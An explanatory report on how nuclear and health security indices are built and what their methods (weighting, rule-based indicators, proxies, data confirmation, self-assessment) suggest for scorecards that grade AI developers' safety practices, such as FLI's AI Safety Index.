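# What nuclear and health security indices teach about scoring AI developers' safety

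## The country indices and the scorecards that grade AI developers

A composite index combines many separate measurements, usually weighted, into a single score. Governments, international organisations and research groups use these indices to compare countries on qualities that no single measurement can capture, such as competitiveness or sustainability. Two prominent security indices rate how well countries guard nuclear material and how ready they are for epidemics. Since 2023, several organisations have rated AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, in much the same way. They break safety or openness into specific questions, gather evidence on each company and publish scores or grades.

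### How a composite index works

Suppose a research group wants to compare how well two countries guard a hazardous material. It chooses three indicators, the separately measured items of an index: whether the law requires background checks on staff, how many times a year inspectors visit, and what share of sites held an alarm drill last year. The first is a yes or a no, the second a count and the third a percentage, so the group has to convert all three to one scale, here from 0 to 100, which is called normalisation. The group then decides how much each indicator should count, and gives background checks half of the total weight because it thinks they matter most.

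| Indicator | Weight | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law requires background checks | 50% | Yes = 100 | No = 0 |
| Inspections a year (12 earns full marks) | 25% | 6 = 50 | 12 = 100 |
| Sites that held an alarm drill | 25% | 30% = 30 | 100% = 100 |
| **Score** | | **70** | **50** |

The score is the sum of each normalised value multiplied by its weight. For Country A that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 70. If the group had weighted the three indicators equally, Country B would have led by 67 to 60, with no change in either country. Country B's score also shows compensation, which means that a high score in one area makes up for a low score in another when they are averaged. Country B gets 50 points for frequent inspections and drills even though no law requires staff checks.

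This sort of averaging is the simplest and most common way to build an index, according to *Composite Indicator(s)*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Real indices have dozens or hundreds of questions, which their makers group into indicators and then into broad categories.

People have long disagreed about whether to take the last step and produce a single figure. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote with the same research centre, sets out the case on each side. A single number is easier to read than many separate ones, lets people follow change over time, and attracts the press and so the attention of policymakers. But it can also hide a serious failing in one area, and it can lead to bad policy if its builders leave out whatever is hard to measure. Opponents of aggregation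 would stop at a good set of indicators, because they regard any choice of weights as arbitrary. The OECD leaves the question open. It compares an index to a mathematical model, which depends more on the builder's craft than on universal rules, and recommends that builders document each step. The invented example gives the opponents some support, since the weights alone decided which country won. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to show readers the rows of the table so that they can apply different weights.

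### The country instruments

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an American non-profit founded in 2001 by the former senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner. It published the first *NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index* in 2012, ahead of a nuclear security summit of world leaders in Seoul. The index grew out of the fear that terrorists would build a crude bomb from stolen material. NTI argued that terrorists would go where the material was most vulnerable, not where there was most of it, so weak protection in one country endangered all the others. No government or international institution had yet assessed nuclear security across the world, so NTI did it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research arm of the group that publishes *The Economist*. NTI hoped that an independent international body would eventually take over the work. Fourteen years after the first edition,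 NTI still runs the index, now with Economist Enterprise.

The first edition scored 32 states that held at least one kilogram of weapons-usable material, using 18 indicators in five categories, and assessed another 144 states on three of those categories. The latest edition, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), came out in September 2026. It covers 175 countries and Taiwan, and it is really three rankings, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment* explains:

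- 22 countries with weapons-usable material, ranked on how they protect it against theft;
- 154 countries and areas with little or none, ranked on how they support global efforts against theft;
- 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities such as power reactors, ranked on how they protect them against sabotage.

The five categories are the quantities of material and number of sites, security and control measures, support for global norms, domestic commitments and capacity, and the risk environment, which includes corruption and armed conflict. Since 2020 NTI has also reviewed how countries secure radioactive sources, but without scores or ranks.

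Most of the questions about security concern rules. In *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026), Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) reports that 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious activities, and only 12 require a cybersecurity assessment every year. A researcher can look for such requirements in published laws and regulations, but these don't show whether the guards at a given site are alert. NTI said at the outset that the index was not a "facility-by-facility review" and that governments would have to judge how well such measures worked.

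NTI's second index, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, applied the same approach to disease. It began as a pilot project in which experts from 12 countries developed a framework, based partly on lessons from the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A $3.56 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder interested in global catastrophic risks, then paid for a full version. When NTI announced the grant, Nunn cited the nuclear index as an example of the value of a sustained index. The stated aims were to hold governments accountable for their spending on health security and to help governments, donors and development banks decide which gaps to fund first.

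NTI built the GHS Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Both global editions cover 195 countries. The average score in the first, published on 24 October 2019, was 40.2 out of 100, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2019) concluded that "no country is fully prepared". The second, published in 2021, has 171 questions under 37 indicators in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, adherence to international norms, and political and security risks. More than 80 researchers collected the public information for the 2021 edition.

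The future of the global edition is less clear. In May 2026 the GHS Index website announced that a third edition was in development with Brown University's Pandemic Center. By July the announcement was gone, and the site described a regional offshoot instead. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa Health Security Index* (2026) assesses all 54 African countries on 190 questions. NTI and Brown developed it with Economist Enterprise and African research institutions, on the recommendation of African public health leaders. It adds topics such as the effect of climate change on health security.

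The World Health Organization (WHO) runs two instruments of a different kind, both based on the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind states to maintain certain basic capacities to deal with outbreaks. Article 54 requires every state party to report its progress each year, as WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* sets out. States have answered an annual questionnaire since 2010. WHO revised it in 2018 and renamed it the State Party Self-assessment Annual Reporting tool, or SPAR, according to WHO's *State Party Self-assessment annual reporting tool*. The 2021 version has 35 indicators covering 15 capacities, up from 24 indicators covering 13. By 2021, 184 of the 196 states parties had sent in their answers, the highest number for any SPAR round up to then, according to the World Bank's *Indicator* notes on these data. States supply the SPAR information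 themselves, and WHO accepts that they interpret the questions differently.

In the other WHO instrument, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), outside experts work through a common set of questions with a country's officials. The experts have access to the people and institutions they assess. According to WHO's *Joint External Evaluation*, the process is meant to measure a country's progress towards the capacities that the regulations require and to recommend priorities. The first version dates from February 2016. The third, described in WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*, has 56 indicators in 19 technical areas, from legal instruments to food safety. A country has to request an evaluation, and 116 had completed one by the end of May 2022.

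These instruments differ mainly in whether countries consent to being assessed. The GHS Index's *Other Resources* page describes the JEE as a process countries can volunteer for and the GHS Index as "an involuntary, independent assessment", even though the two share many standards. NTI can therefore score every country, including unwilling ones, but it must rely mostly on public information. WHO's evaluators learn more about each country they assess, but they can assess only countries that invite them.

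### The scorecards for AI developers

The AI scorecards resemble NTI's indices more than WHO's instruments, because private organisations produce them and the companies cannot opt out of being graded. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. FLI publishes the index to show how responsibly the leading companies behave and to make their claims and commitments comparable. The first edition, in November 2024, graded six companies, and FLI lists further editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

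The July 2026 edition, which FLI calls Summer 2026, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, meaning the tests that companies run or allow outsiders to run;
- current harms, which includes results on safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents;
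- safety frameworks, the policies in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them;
- existential safety, or preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

FLI also sent every company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine replied. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. FLI averaged these grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

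Three other projects cover narrower ground. SaferAI, an AI governance and research non-profit, rates and ranks companies' published safety frameworks. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models; its first two editions date from October 2023 and May 2024. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI's latest update was in July 2026 and AI Lab Watch's was on 15 September 2025. Companies rewrite their policies within a year, so AI Lab Watch's assessments are already out of date.

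These scorecards also draw on one another. FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, but its own reviewers assign the scores. For the companies' technical safety research, it starts with AI Lab Watch's list and adds later papers. If two scorecards both rate a company's framework as weak, the ratings may rest on the same evidence, so they are not necessarily independent findings.

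### How far the comparison holds

Organisations that score countries and those that score AI companies both work from the outside, and their subjects have reasons to keep secrets. Neither the Nuclear Threat Initiative nor the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the power to inspect a site or demand a document. In 2012 the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that its index contained gaps and errors that only governments could fix, because the errors came from a lack of transparency. FLI has the same problem. It does not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, the files that hold a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. It also cannot check individual claims, and it calls its need to take official reports as truthful "a significant limitation".

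AI has partial counterparts to the two WHO tools. Companies can report on their own safety practices through a scheme the G7 set up, and the OECD compared the submissions in 2025. The scheme resembles SPAR, except that companies have no legal duty to report. Some companies also let outside testers examine a model before release, and FLI gives credit for that, but FLI's own reviewers have far less access to the nine companies than a JEE team has to a country.

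The disasters that matter most are also rare, though not equally so. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, and the extreme risks in FLI's existential safety domain concern systems that companies have not yet built. Scorers in these two fields therefore cannot simply count catastrophes and check whether countries or companies with low scores had more of them. Health is the exception because outbreaks happen every year, and COVID-19 struck almost every country in the GHS Index within months of its first edition.

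The most obvious difference is the number of subjects. With 195 countries, a statistician can test whether higher scores go with better results after allowing for wealth or age. Nine companies are too few for that, and small disagreements among reviewers can decide a rank. On FLI's scale, where an A is worth 4.0, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. FLI chooses the companies by consulting a leaderboard of model capability and requiring at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time. A small field has the advantage that an expert can read the evidence on every company, which no one could do for 195 health systems.

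AI developers also change faster than countries do. Nuclear security laws tend to change slowly. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, no further country has started requiring joint exercises between a site's guards and outside responders since 2023. There are exceptions, such as the sharp fall in the United States' score in 2026, but an index that appears every two or three years can usually keep up. FLI publishes about every seven months and still misses developments such as DeepSeek's V4 model, which was released after FLI had fixed its list of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems came close to a danger threshold, so a grade that rewarded such a pledge would have become outdated when the pledge changed.

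Country indices can also draw on agreed standards. NTI can check whether a state has ratified a treaty, and the GHS Index can build on regulations that nearly all states have accepted. The equivalent standards for AI are recent and uneven. FLI gives its reviewers background summaries of the European Union's code of practice, several American state laws and China's regulations, but leaves them to decide what good practice is.

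AI developers face a commercial rivalry that has no close parallel among countries. Although states compete too, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *Global Health Security Index* can appeal to a common interest when it urges each country to be open about its capacities, since neighbours want to know that it can stop an outbreak. An AI developer that describes its methods in detail may help a competitor, and one that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a company that does not. Several developers now say that they would slow down only if their rivals did the same, so part of their conduct depends on companies that are graded separately. A low score can also help a poor country attract funds, because NTI wants donors to use the index to find and fill gaps, but a failing grade does not help an AI developer in this way.

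## Deciding what the score should mean and choosing indicators

A scorer has to decide what a high score should tell readers before choosing questions. Otherwise readers will decide for themselves, as they did with the GHS Index. The *GHS Index Methodology* (2021), by Economist Impact (formerly the Economist Intelligence Unit), says the score assesses the capacities a country already has and warns against reading it as a prediction. But *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, a critique of the 2019 edition, treats the index as a forecast of how well countries would do in a pandemic. That reading is partly understandable. *Alternative Global Health Security Indexes for Risk Analysis of COVID-19* quotes the index's website as giving priority to "functional, tested, proven capabilities", and most readers would expect a country with proven capabilities to do well.

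The critique also tentatively suggests that an index has value if its users make better decisions than they would without it. A scorer can apply that test at the outset by naming the decision the index is meant to improve. A donor looking for gaps to fund needs different questions from a regulator deciding which AI developer to inspect first.

### Four kinds of indicator

An indicator can capture one of four things:

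- the size of the hazard, such as the kilograms of plutonium in a country;
- rules and promises on paper, such as laws, plans, company policies and signed pledges;
- practice, meaning what people do, such as running a drill or testing a model;
- results, meaning what came of it, such as thefts, infections or harm to users.

The table groups the categories of three indices by what their questions mainly measure. The grouping is approximate because nearly every category mixes two or more kinds of question.

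| | NTI Index | GHS Index | FLI's AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Quantities and sites; risk environment | Risk environment | None |
| Rules and promises | Security and control measures; global norms; domestic commitments and capacity | Prevention; rapid response; international norms | Safety frameworks; governance and accountability |
| Practice | None | Detection and reporting; health system | Risk assessment; existential safety; information sharing |
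| Results | None | None | Current harms |

The nuclear index is the easiest to classify. On one hazard question, a country that keeps weapons-usable material at only one site earns three points, and a country with a hundred or more such sites earns none. The category called "security and control measures" mostly covers legal requirements rather than practice, for instance whether regulations require nuclear facilities to have protection against cyberattack. A few questions in other categories do cover practice, such as whether a country has hosted a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review its physical protection. None of the subindicators counts thefts or acts of sabotage.

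The GHS Index mixes the kinds of indicator more freely. Under prevention, researchers check whether the law requires a prescription for antibiotics, which is a rule, and whether the country monitors disease in wild animals, which is a practice. Under rapid response, they look for a national exercise in the past year that included private companies, and for evidence that a president or minister has spread misinformation about infectious diseases. Of the index's indicators, vaccination rates come closest to measuring a result.

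The question about emergency stockpiles shows how an indicator can shift from measuring a capacity to measuring a procedure. Ideally, Economist Impact would have assessed whether each country's stockpile was large enough, but no international standard defines "enough", and governments reveal little about what they store. The researchers instead asked whether the country conducts or requires a yearly review of its stockpile, so a country can get full marks even if its stockpile is too small.

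The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) domains lean more towards practice. For risk assessment, FLI looks at tests that companies have carried out and sets aside stated commitments. It asks, for example, whether a company rewards outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. FLI's "current harms" domain is the only category in the three indices that deals mainly with results. Even there, safety benchmark scores are laboratory results, and FLI calls them a floor.

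### Rules as a stand-in for practice

Economist Impact acknowledges in its methodology for the 2023 nuclear index that assessing individual sites would give NTI important "ground-truth" information. But countries keep the security arrangements at each site secret for good reason, since publishing details of the locks, cameras and wall thicknesses would help a thief. The index therefore assumes that a country with appropriate laws and regulations is more likely than a country without them to have sound security at each facility.

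This is a modest claim about likelihood, and it has a plausible mechanism. The operator of a nuclear site does not write the regulations, and a regulator can punish an operator who ignores them, so NTI gives credit for an independent regulator. The assumption is weakest where a state passes laws that it doesn't enforce. The index captures such failures only indirectly, through its indicators for corruption and the quality of government, and its data cannot show how often they occur.

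Because NTI had chosen to score rules, it could ask simple questions. Economist Impact made its subindicators yes-or-no wherever it could, so that a second team of researchers would be likely to arrive at the same scores. Researchers asked to rate a country's cybersecurity rules from one to ten would each apply their own standard. Strict definitions also help. A country gets credit for a law on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure only if the law specifically includes nuclear facilities.

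A score is valid if it measures what it claims to measure, and a repeatable score can fail that test because two teams can agree on the answer to an irrelevant question. A yes-or-no question also gives the same mark to a minimal rule and a thorough one, and it stops separating countries once most of them can answer yes. Both indices have therefore added intermediate scores to some questions. The GHS Index gives half credit for several kinds of plan if they cover only one disease, such as COVID-19. In 2020 NTI asked only whether a country published annual reports on nuclear security. Since 2023 a single report has earned one point, and two or more in consecutive years have earned two. A second researcher could still apply these scores because each one is defined.

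Yes-or-no questions are poorly suited to regulations that set a goal and leave the method to the operator. A traditional rule might require drug tests at fixed intervals, which a researcher can mark as present or absent. Under a goal-based rule, the state specifies the kinds of attack a facility must withstand, and the operator designs the defence. Some countries have replaced fixed tests with continuous vetting, in which all staff learn to watch their colleagues' behaviour and report anything unusual, and a report leads to a formal check. Supporters argue that operators take more responsibility under such rules and can adapt faster than a regulator can rewrite its requirements. But a country that dropped the drug tests might lose a point even if its security had improved. Economist Impact decided these cases one by one, which reintroduced some of the judgement that the yes-or-no questions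 had avoided, and it expects the problem to grow.

Scorers of AI developers face this problem from the start. The European Union's code of practice calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and lists several acceptable methods. One is the human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without help from AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made such trials a separate indicator, so a company that prefers another method risks losing credit. No company had run one on the flagship model that FLI assessed in summer 2026, although Anthropic had run one on its previous model. An indicator that every company fails cannot affect the ranking, but companies can still learn from it what the scorer expects, which is a reason to keep a few such indicators.

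### Whether to count the hazard

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) marks countries down for holding more weapons-usable material, for keeping it at more sites and for adding to it. In 2026 it also began to ask about the fuel cycle, for instance whether a country has enrichment or reprocessing plants. The reasoning is that more material in more places gives thieves more chances, however good the guards are. Governments can also change how much they hold. According to Economist Impact, ten countries got rid of all or most of their stock between 2012 and 2018, while NTI's 2023 edition named eight, including France, India and the United Kingdom, that had enlarged theirs over the previous three years.

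The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is the capability of its models. FLI uses capability to decide which companies to include but does not lower a company's grade for having more capable models.

There is a good case for deducting points for capability, because the damage a careless company can cause depends on what its models can do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic has FLI's best grade and Mistral its worst, but Mistral may not be the more dangerous company if its models can do much less. A deduction for capability would also reward a company that held back a dangerous model or chose not to train it.

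One argument against lowering a developer's score for capability is that capability is what these companies sell. It also has protective uses, since a model that finds vulnerabilities can help defenders fix them. If the score fell with every better model, it would mostly track who was ahead, and the leaders would have a reason to dismiss it. If high scores on some indicators could offset low scores on others, a company with weak models and no safeguards would also collect unearned points for a low hazard. A country that gives up its plutonium leaves one fewer target for thieves, but when a developer gives up a capability, a rival with worse practices may supply it a few months later.

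NTI's sabotage ranking suggests a better solution than a deduction. Two of its subindicators give credit only where regulations require a graded approach, in which protection rises with the radiological harm an attack could cause. A scorecard could likewise raise the standard for full marks as a developer's models become more capable. A developer whose model can break into computer networks unaided would need stricter testing and tighter security than one whose model cannot. The scorer could also print a measure of capability beside the grade. Companies might then avoid testing for dangerous abilities, because an unmeasured ability would not raise the standard, so the scorer would have to treat a missing test as a sign of high capability.

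### What FLI and SaferAI chose to measure

To judge the text of safety frameworks, FLI uses the four indicators it took from SaferAI:

- risk identification: how systematically the company looks for dangers;
- risk analysis and evaluation: whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a response;
- risk treatment: what safeguards it plans, and how it will monitor them;
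- risk governance: who is responsible, and who oversees them independently.

SaferAI rates only how good a company's risk management plan is as written, so its score has a clear meaning. FLI's overall grade combines the same judgement with incident records, research output and political conduct. This covers more of what readers care about, but two companies can get the same grade for quite different reasons.

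The argument for grading text resembles NTI's: the documents are public, and a reviewer can point to the passage that is weak or missing. For example, FLI's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. But NTI's assumption about regulations fits AI developers poorly, because a developer writes and interprets its own framework and can rewrite it, as four companies did with their pledges to pause. New laws may narrow this difference. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have met the act's obligations, including those on safety frameworks. Until such audits exist, the text of a framework should count for less of the score than evidence that the company has followed it.

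Two of FLI's ten indicators for information sharing are harder to defend. One gives credit for answering FLI's own survey. Answering is an act of openness, but the answers already help a company on every indicator they are relevant to, so the company benefits twice. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, the survey would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points on FLI's scale. That is small, but Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. NTI also invites countries to comment on their draft scores, but it has no indicator that rewards them for replying.

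The other indicator records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. An endorsement may be some evidence of a company's intentions, but the indicator rewards agreement with one policy, which a careful developer might reject for honest reasons. FLI also campaigns on AI policy itself, so it is poorly placed to score companies on whether they agree.

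NTI is more cautious about promises. It gives credit for a progress report only if the government describes specific steps from the past two years, and a report that mentions only ratifying a treaty doesn't count. NTI also lists nine voluntary commitments but caps the points at six, so a country can decline any three and still get full marks.

The most serious omission by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the protection of model weights, which it leaves out because companies disclose too little about it. FLI instead looks at how companies assess their models' cybersecurity risks, but that mostly covers the danger that a model will help hackers rather than the danger that hackers will steal it. NTI treats protection against theft as central, and security and control measures count the most in its theft ranking.

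NTI faces at least as much secrecy but keeps the indicators. It asks about requirements and leaves out the details of each site. Where a government publishes nothing and will not answer questions, Economist Impact gives a zero or uses a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for something researchers cannot observe directly. For Iran, Israel and North Korea, the proxy for physical protection was the sophistication of the armed forces. That proxy is crude, because a modern army may still guard a warehouse badly, but a country gains nothing by withholding information. When FLI drops the subject, a company can withhold information without lowering its score.

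A scorecard could include questions whose answers would be of little use to a thief, such as which published security standard a company has committed to meet and whether an outside firm has tested its defences in the past year. Some of this information is already public. FLI's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for tying its safety framework to security levels based on the work of RAND, an American research organisation.

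### One indicator, written badly and then well

Suppose a scorer uses the question "Does the company allow outside experts to test its models before release?" On the evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered for summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would earn the point, and the other five companies would not. But a company could also earn it by giving a friendly consultant access to a model for an afternoon. Because of the word "allow", even a written policy would be enough, without any test having taken place.

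FLI's own indicator is much more detailed, covering the testers' identity, access, time, pay and freedom to publish. But reviewers have to turn all this into a grade by themselves, and two of them may do it differently.

A ladder of steps is one way to make such judgements repeatable, and NTI uses one for IAEA reviews. A country gets one point for requesting a review, two for having hosted one, three if that was within the past five years, and four if it has also published a summary. The fifth step is mistaken, or at least ambiguous, because its wording gives all five points to any country that has hosted a review within five years, which would make the third and fourth steps pointless. Using a ladder also means assuming that good practices arrive in a fixed order. Separate yes-or-no questions about one named AI model avoid both problems.

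The table applies five such questions to FLI's evidence on the four companies that had outside testing. Each yes earns a point, and "not stated" earns none.

| Question about the flagship model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a named outside organisation test it for severe risks before release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did a tester have continuous access for at least two weeks? | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
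| Did a tester get a version with the safety filters off? | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the tests end before staff used the model widely? | Not stated | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Could testers publish their results without the company's approval? | No | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Points out of 5** | **1** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

The third question follows the European Union's code of practice, under which adequate access includes access to the model version with the fewest safety measures. The two-week minimum is more arbitrary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported a longest access period of two to three weeks, and a scorer might reasonably require a longer period.

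The four companies no longer tie, and each can see what it would have to change. OpenAI would need to finish its outside tests earlier, because they ended after staff were already using the model widely. Anthropic's low score may reflect missing information more than poor testing, and publishing the details could show whether it does. None of the five questions covers what a company did with the findings. A sixth could cover whether it has published the problems testers found and the changes it made before release.

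## Collecting evidence and handling self-reported data

Anthropic earned one point out of five for outside testing, and three of its five answers were missing. A scorer can try to fill such gaps by searching public documents again, asking the company, or asking outsiders who have had access. NTI and WHO have tried all three with countries, and the choice of method can greatly affect a country's score.

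### How NTI checks its draft scores

Economist Impact did most of the research for the 2023 nuclear index between June 2022 and February 2023, with a network of more than 900 country experts and regional specialists. They read laws, licensing conditions, government and academic reports, websites and local news, and gave each country a preliminary score on every indicator. Governments could then review and dispute their preliminary scores in a step called data confirmation.

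In early December 2022, NTI and Economist Impact contacted all 49 countries and areas that have weapons-usable material, nuclear facilities or both. Each received a form showing its preliminary scores. Officials could agree with a score or propose a different answer and justify it. Governments had until mid-March 2023 to reply. The researchers wrote back to officials whose answers were unclear, then reconsidered the scores using the replies.

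Data confirmation corrects mistakes and also brings in new information. Governments sometimes classify their nuclear security rules, and an official can tell the researchers about a requirement that no outsider could look up. Economist Impact may take such a statement into account, which makes the score more complete but bases part of it on a claim that readers cannot check.

Twenty-six of the 49 governments replied. They represented 10 of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material and 16 of the other 27 countries and areas. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United Kingdom is on Economist Impact's list of official replies, so the check was weakest for the countries where the stakes are highest. Participation also seems to have fallen, since the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote before an earlier edition that more than half of the governments with weapons-usable material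 had taken part in previous rounds. China began taking part in 2020 but is not on the 2023 list. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's description of the 2026 edition lists the expert advisers but not the number of governments that replied.

In a few cases, a government's reply in 2023 contradicted what it had said in an earlier year. Economist Impact first asked the government about the discrepancy. If the government did not answer, the researchers looked for more evidence and sometimes had to make "reasonable assumptions". They also corrected old scores that turned out to be wrong, so that a corrected answer would not look like a change in security. Economist Impact does not name the governments or describe the contradictions, so readers cannot tell whether officials had misread a question, changed their interpretation of a rule or given a false answer. The researchers could notice the contradictions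 only because they had kept the earlier replies and asked similar questions again.

Data confirmation can also introduce bias, because officials have much more reason to dispute scores that are too low than scores that are too high. Countries that reply may therefore gain on countries that don't, even if every correction is accurate. However, some replies about the GHS Index led Economist Impact to lower a score. A scorer could measure the bias by publishing the draft scores beside the final ones.

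### Scoring governments that stay silent

Economist Impact gives governments that do not disclose information a zero or a proxy score, arguing that missing information reduces public and international confidence in their security. This policy is defensible, but a reader cannot tell from a zero alone whether a country lacks a rule or hides it.

Economist Impact scored Iran, Israel and North Korea by proxy on physical protection at nuclear sites, an indicator worth five points. A country normally earns one point each for requiring physical protection, on-site reviews and a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to withstand. It can earn two more for requiring tests and assessments. Economist Impact found no public information on these points for the three countries, where the military (or, in Israel, a civil defence force) guards the sites, so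 it scored their armed forces instead. A country with obsolete equipment and no military research would get 0, and one with new, highly sophisticated equipment and huge investment would get 4. Economist Impact withheld the fifth point because it considered full marks inappropriate for a country scored by proxy.

The table compares four invented countries on this indicator.

| Country | Evidence | Points out of 5 | Score out of 100 |
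|---|---|---|---|
| A | Published rules that meet every requirement | 5 | 100 |
| B | No published rules, very advanced armed forces | 4 | 80 |
| C | Published rules that meet every requirement except tests | 3 | 60 |
| D | No published rules and no proxy | 0 | 0 |

Country B loses a point by keeping its rules secret if they are as good as country A's, but gains a point if they are only as good as country C's. The limit of 4 therefore removes the reward for secrecy only where a country's published rules would have earned at least 4 anyway. The practical danger is smaller than it appears from the table, because Economist Impact uses this proxy only for countries that rely mainly on military protection. A government with civilian guards could not expect to get country B's score by taking its regulations offline.

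Economist Impact made similar assumptions elsewhere. It gave Israel partial credit for cybersecurity because the Israel Defense Forces have a unit that defends critical computer systems. But it scored Israel conservatively on accounting for nuclear material, although its experts thought Israel very probably had rules on this. Soldiers do not usually do that work, so the researchers put the burden of proof on Israel. Israel's secrecy therefore lowered its score more on nuclear material accounting than on cybersecurity. China's published rules do not specify which checks nuclear staff must pass, so Economist Impact relied on experts in Chinese nuclear policy, who confirmed that facilities vet their staff.

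Scoring missing information as zero is the only way to guarantee that a government never gains by staying silent. But a zero for physical protection would suggest that Israel leaves its nuclear material unguarded, which is implausible. A proxy such as the quality of the army's equipment is probably closer to the truth, but it gives governments less incentive to publish. A scorer can reduce this conflict by publishing two scores, one that counts only confirmed evidence and one that includes estimates, and by marking every estimate. Scorers of AI developers will face the same choice if they assess the protection of model weights. They might be tempted to use a company's size or wealth as a proxy, but that would be about as crude as using the quality of an army's equipment.

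### Relying on public documents alone

For the GHS Index, Economist Impact accepted only published evidence. An official who disputed a draft score had to point to a public document that the researchers had missed. NTI (2021) justifies the rule by saying that interviews would take up the time of officials who should be improving health security, and that public information is useful to other countries and to a country's own health workers.

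Under this rule, anyone can repeat the research, but the score also depends on what a government puts online. NTI accepts that it may underestimate countries that have not published their laws and plans, or that deliberately keep their biosecurity rules private. The index also cannot include things that leave no public record, such as how active a working group of several ministries is, or how long officials take to start a response once they have identified an emergency. Response time is close to what many readers would mean by preparedness.

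Only 19 of the 195 countries (about 10%) replied when Economist Impact sent out the draft health index results in 2021, compared with 53% for the nuclear index in 2023. Canada, Rwanda and Liechtenstein replied, but the United States, China and India did not. Several things could explain the lower response rate. Economist Impact sent its requests through embassies and United Nations missions, which then had to find the right health officials. Governments had about two months to reply, in the middle of a pandemic, and the ban on unpublished evidence left them with less to contribute.

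Not all of the indices' sources are public. For political stability and corruption, both indices have used ratings from the Economist Intelligence Unit, whose analysts draw on "open and closed sources", according to Economist Impact. Readers therefore cannot fully check how the analysts reached a rating. In the 2021 review of the GHS Index, Economist Impact asked governments mainly about plans and laws, rather than figures from central databases or its own group's ratings. In 2026 NTI revised the nuclear index's risk indicators to use more outside data, including a dataset of armed conflict locations that lets researchers measure how close fighting is to a nuclear site.

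NTI's new index for Africa keeps the rule on public sources but changes who reviews the draft. According to NTI's *Methodology* (2026), Brown University checked the preliminary results with the University of Tunis El Manar and the University of the Witwatersrand. The document mentions no review by governments. Academics have less reason than officials to argue for a higher score, though they may not know of an obscure document that an official could find easily. The index's data file also contains a United Nations score for each country's online government services, which readers can use to check how closely the health security scores follow the quality of government websites.

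### What outside evaluators find

Many countries have both scored themselves (SPAR) and invited outside experts to score them (JEE) using WHO's two instruments, so their self-reports can be tested directly. WHO added the outside evaluations partly because self-reporting had a poor reputation. Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul (2020), in *Are countries’ self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?*, note that only 60 countries submitted a self-assessment in 2014. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, many of the panels that reviewed the response called the self-assessment process flawed.

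Self-assessment can require officials from several sectors to agree on each score. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials responsible for human health, animal health, the environment and national security in Sierra Leone meet for two or three days each year, with support from WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Small groups discuss the evidence for each indicator and recommend scores, which the whole meeting must agree to.

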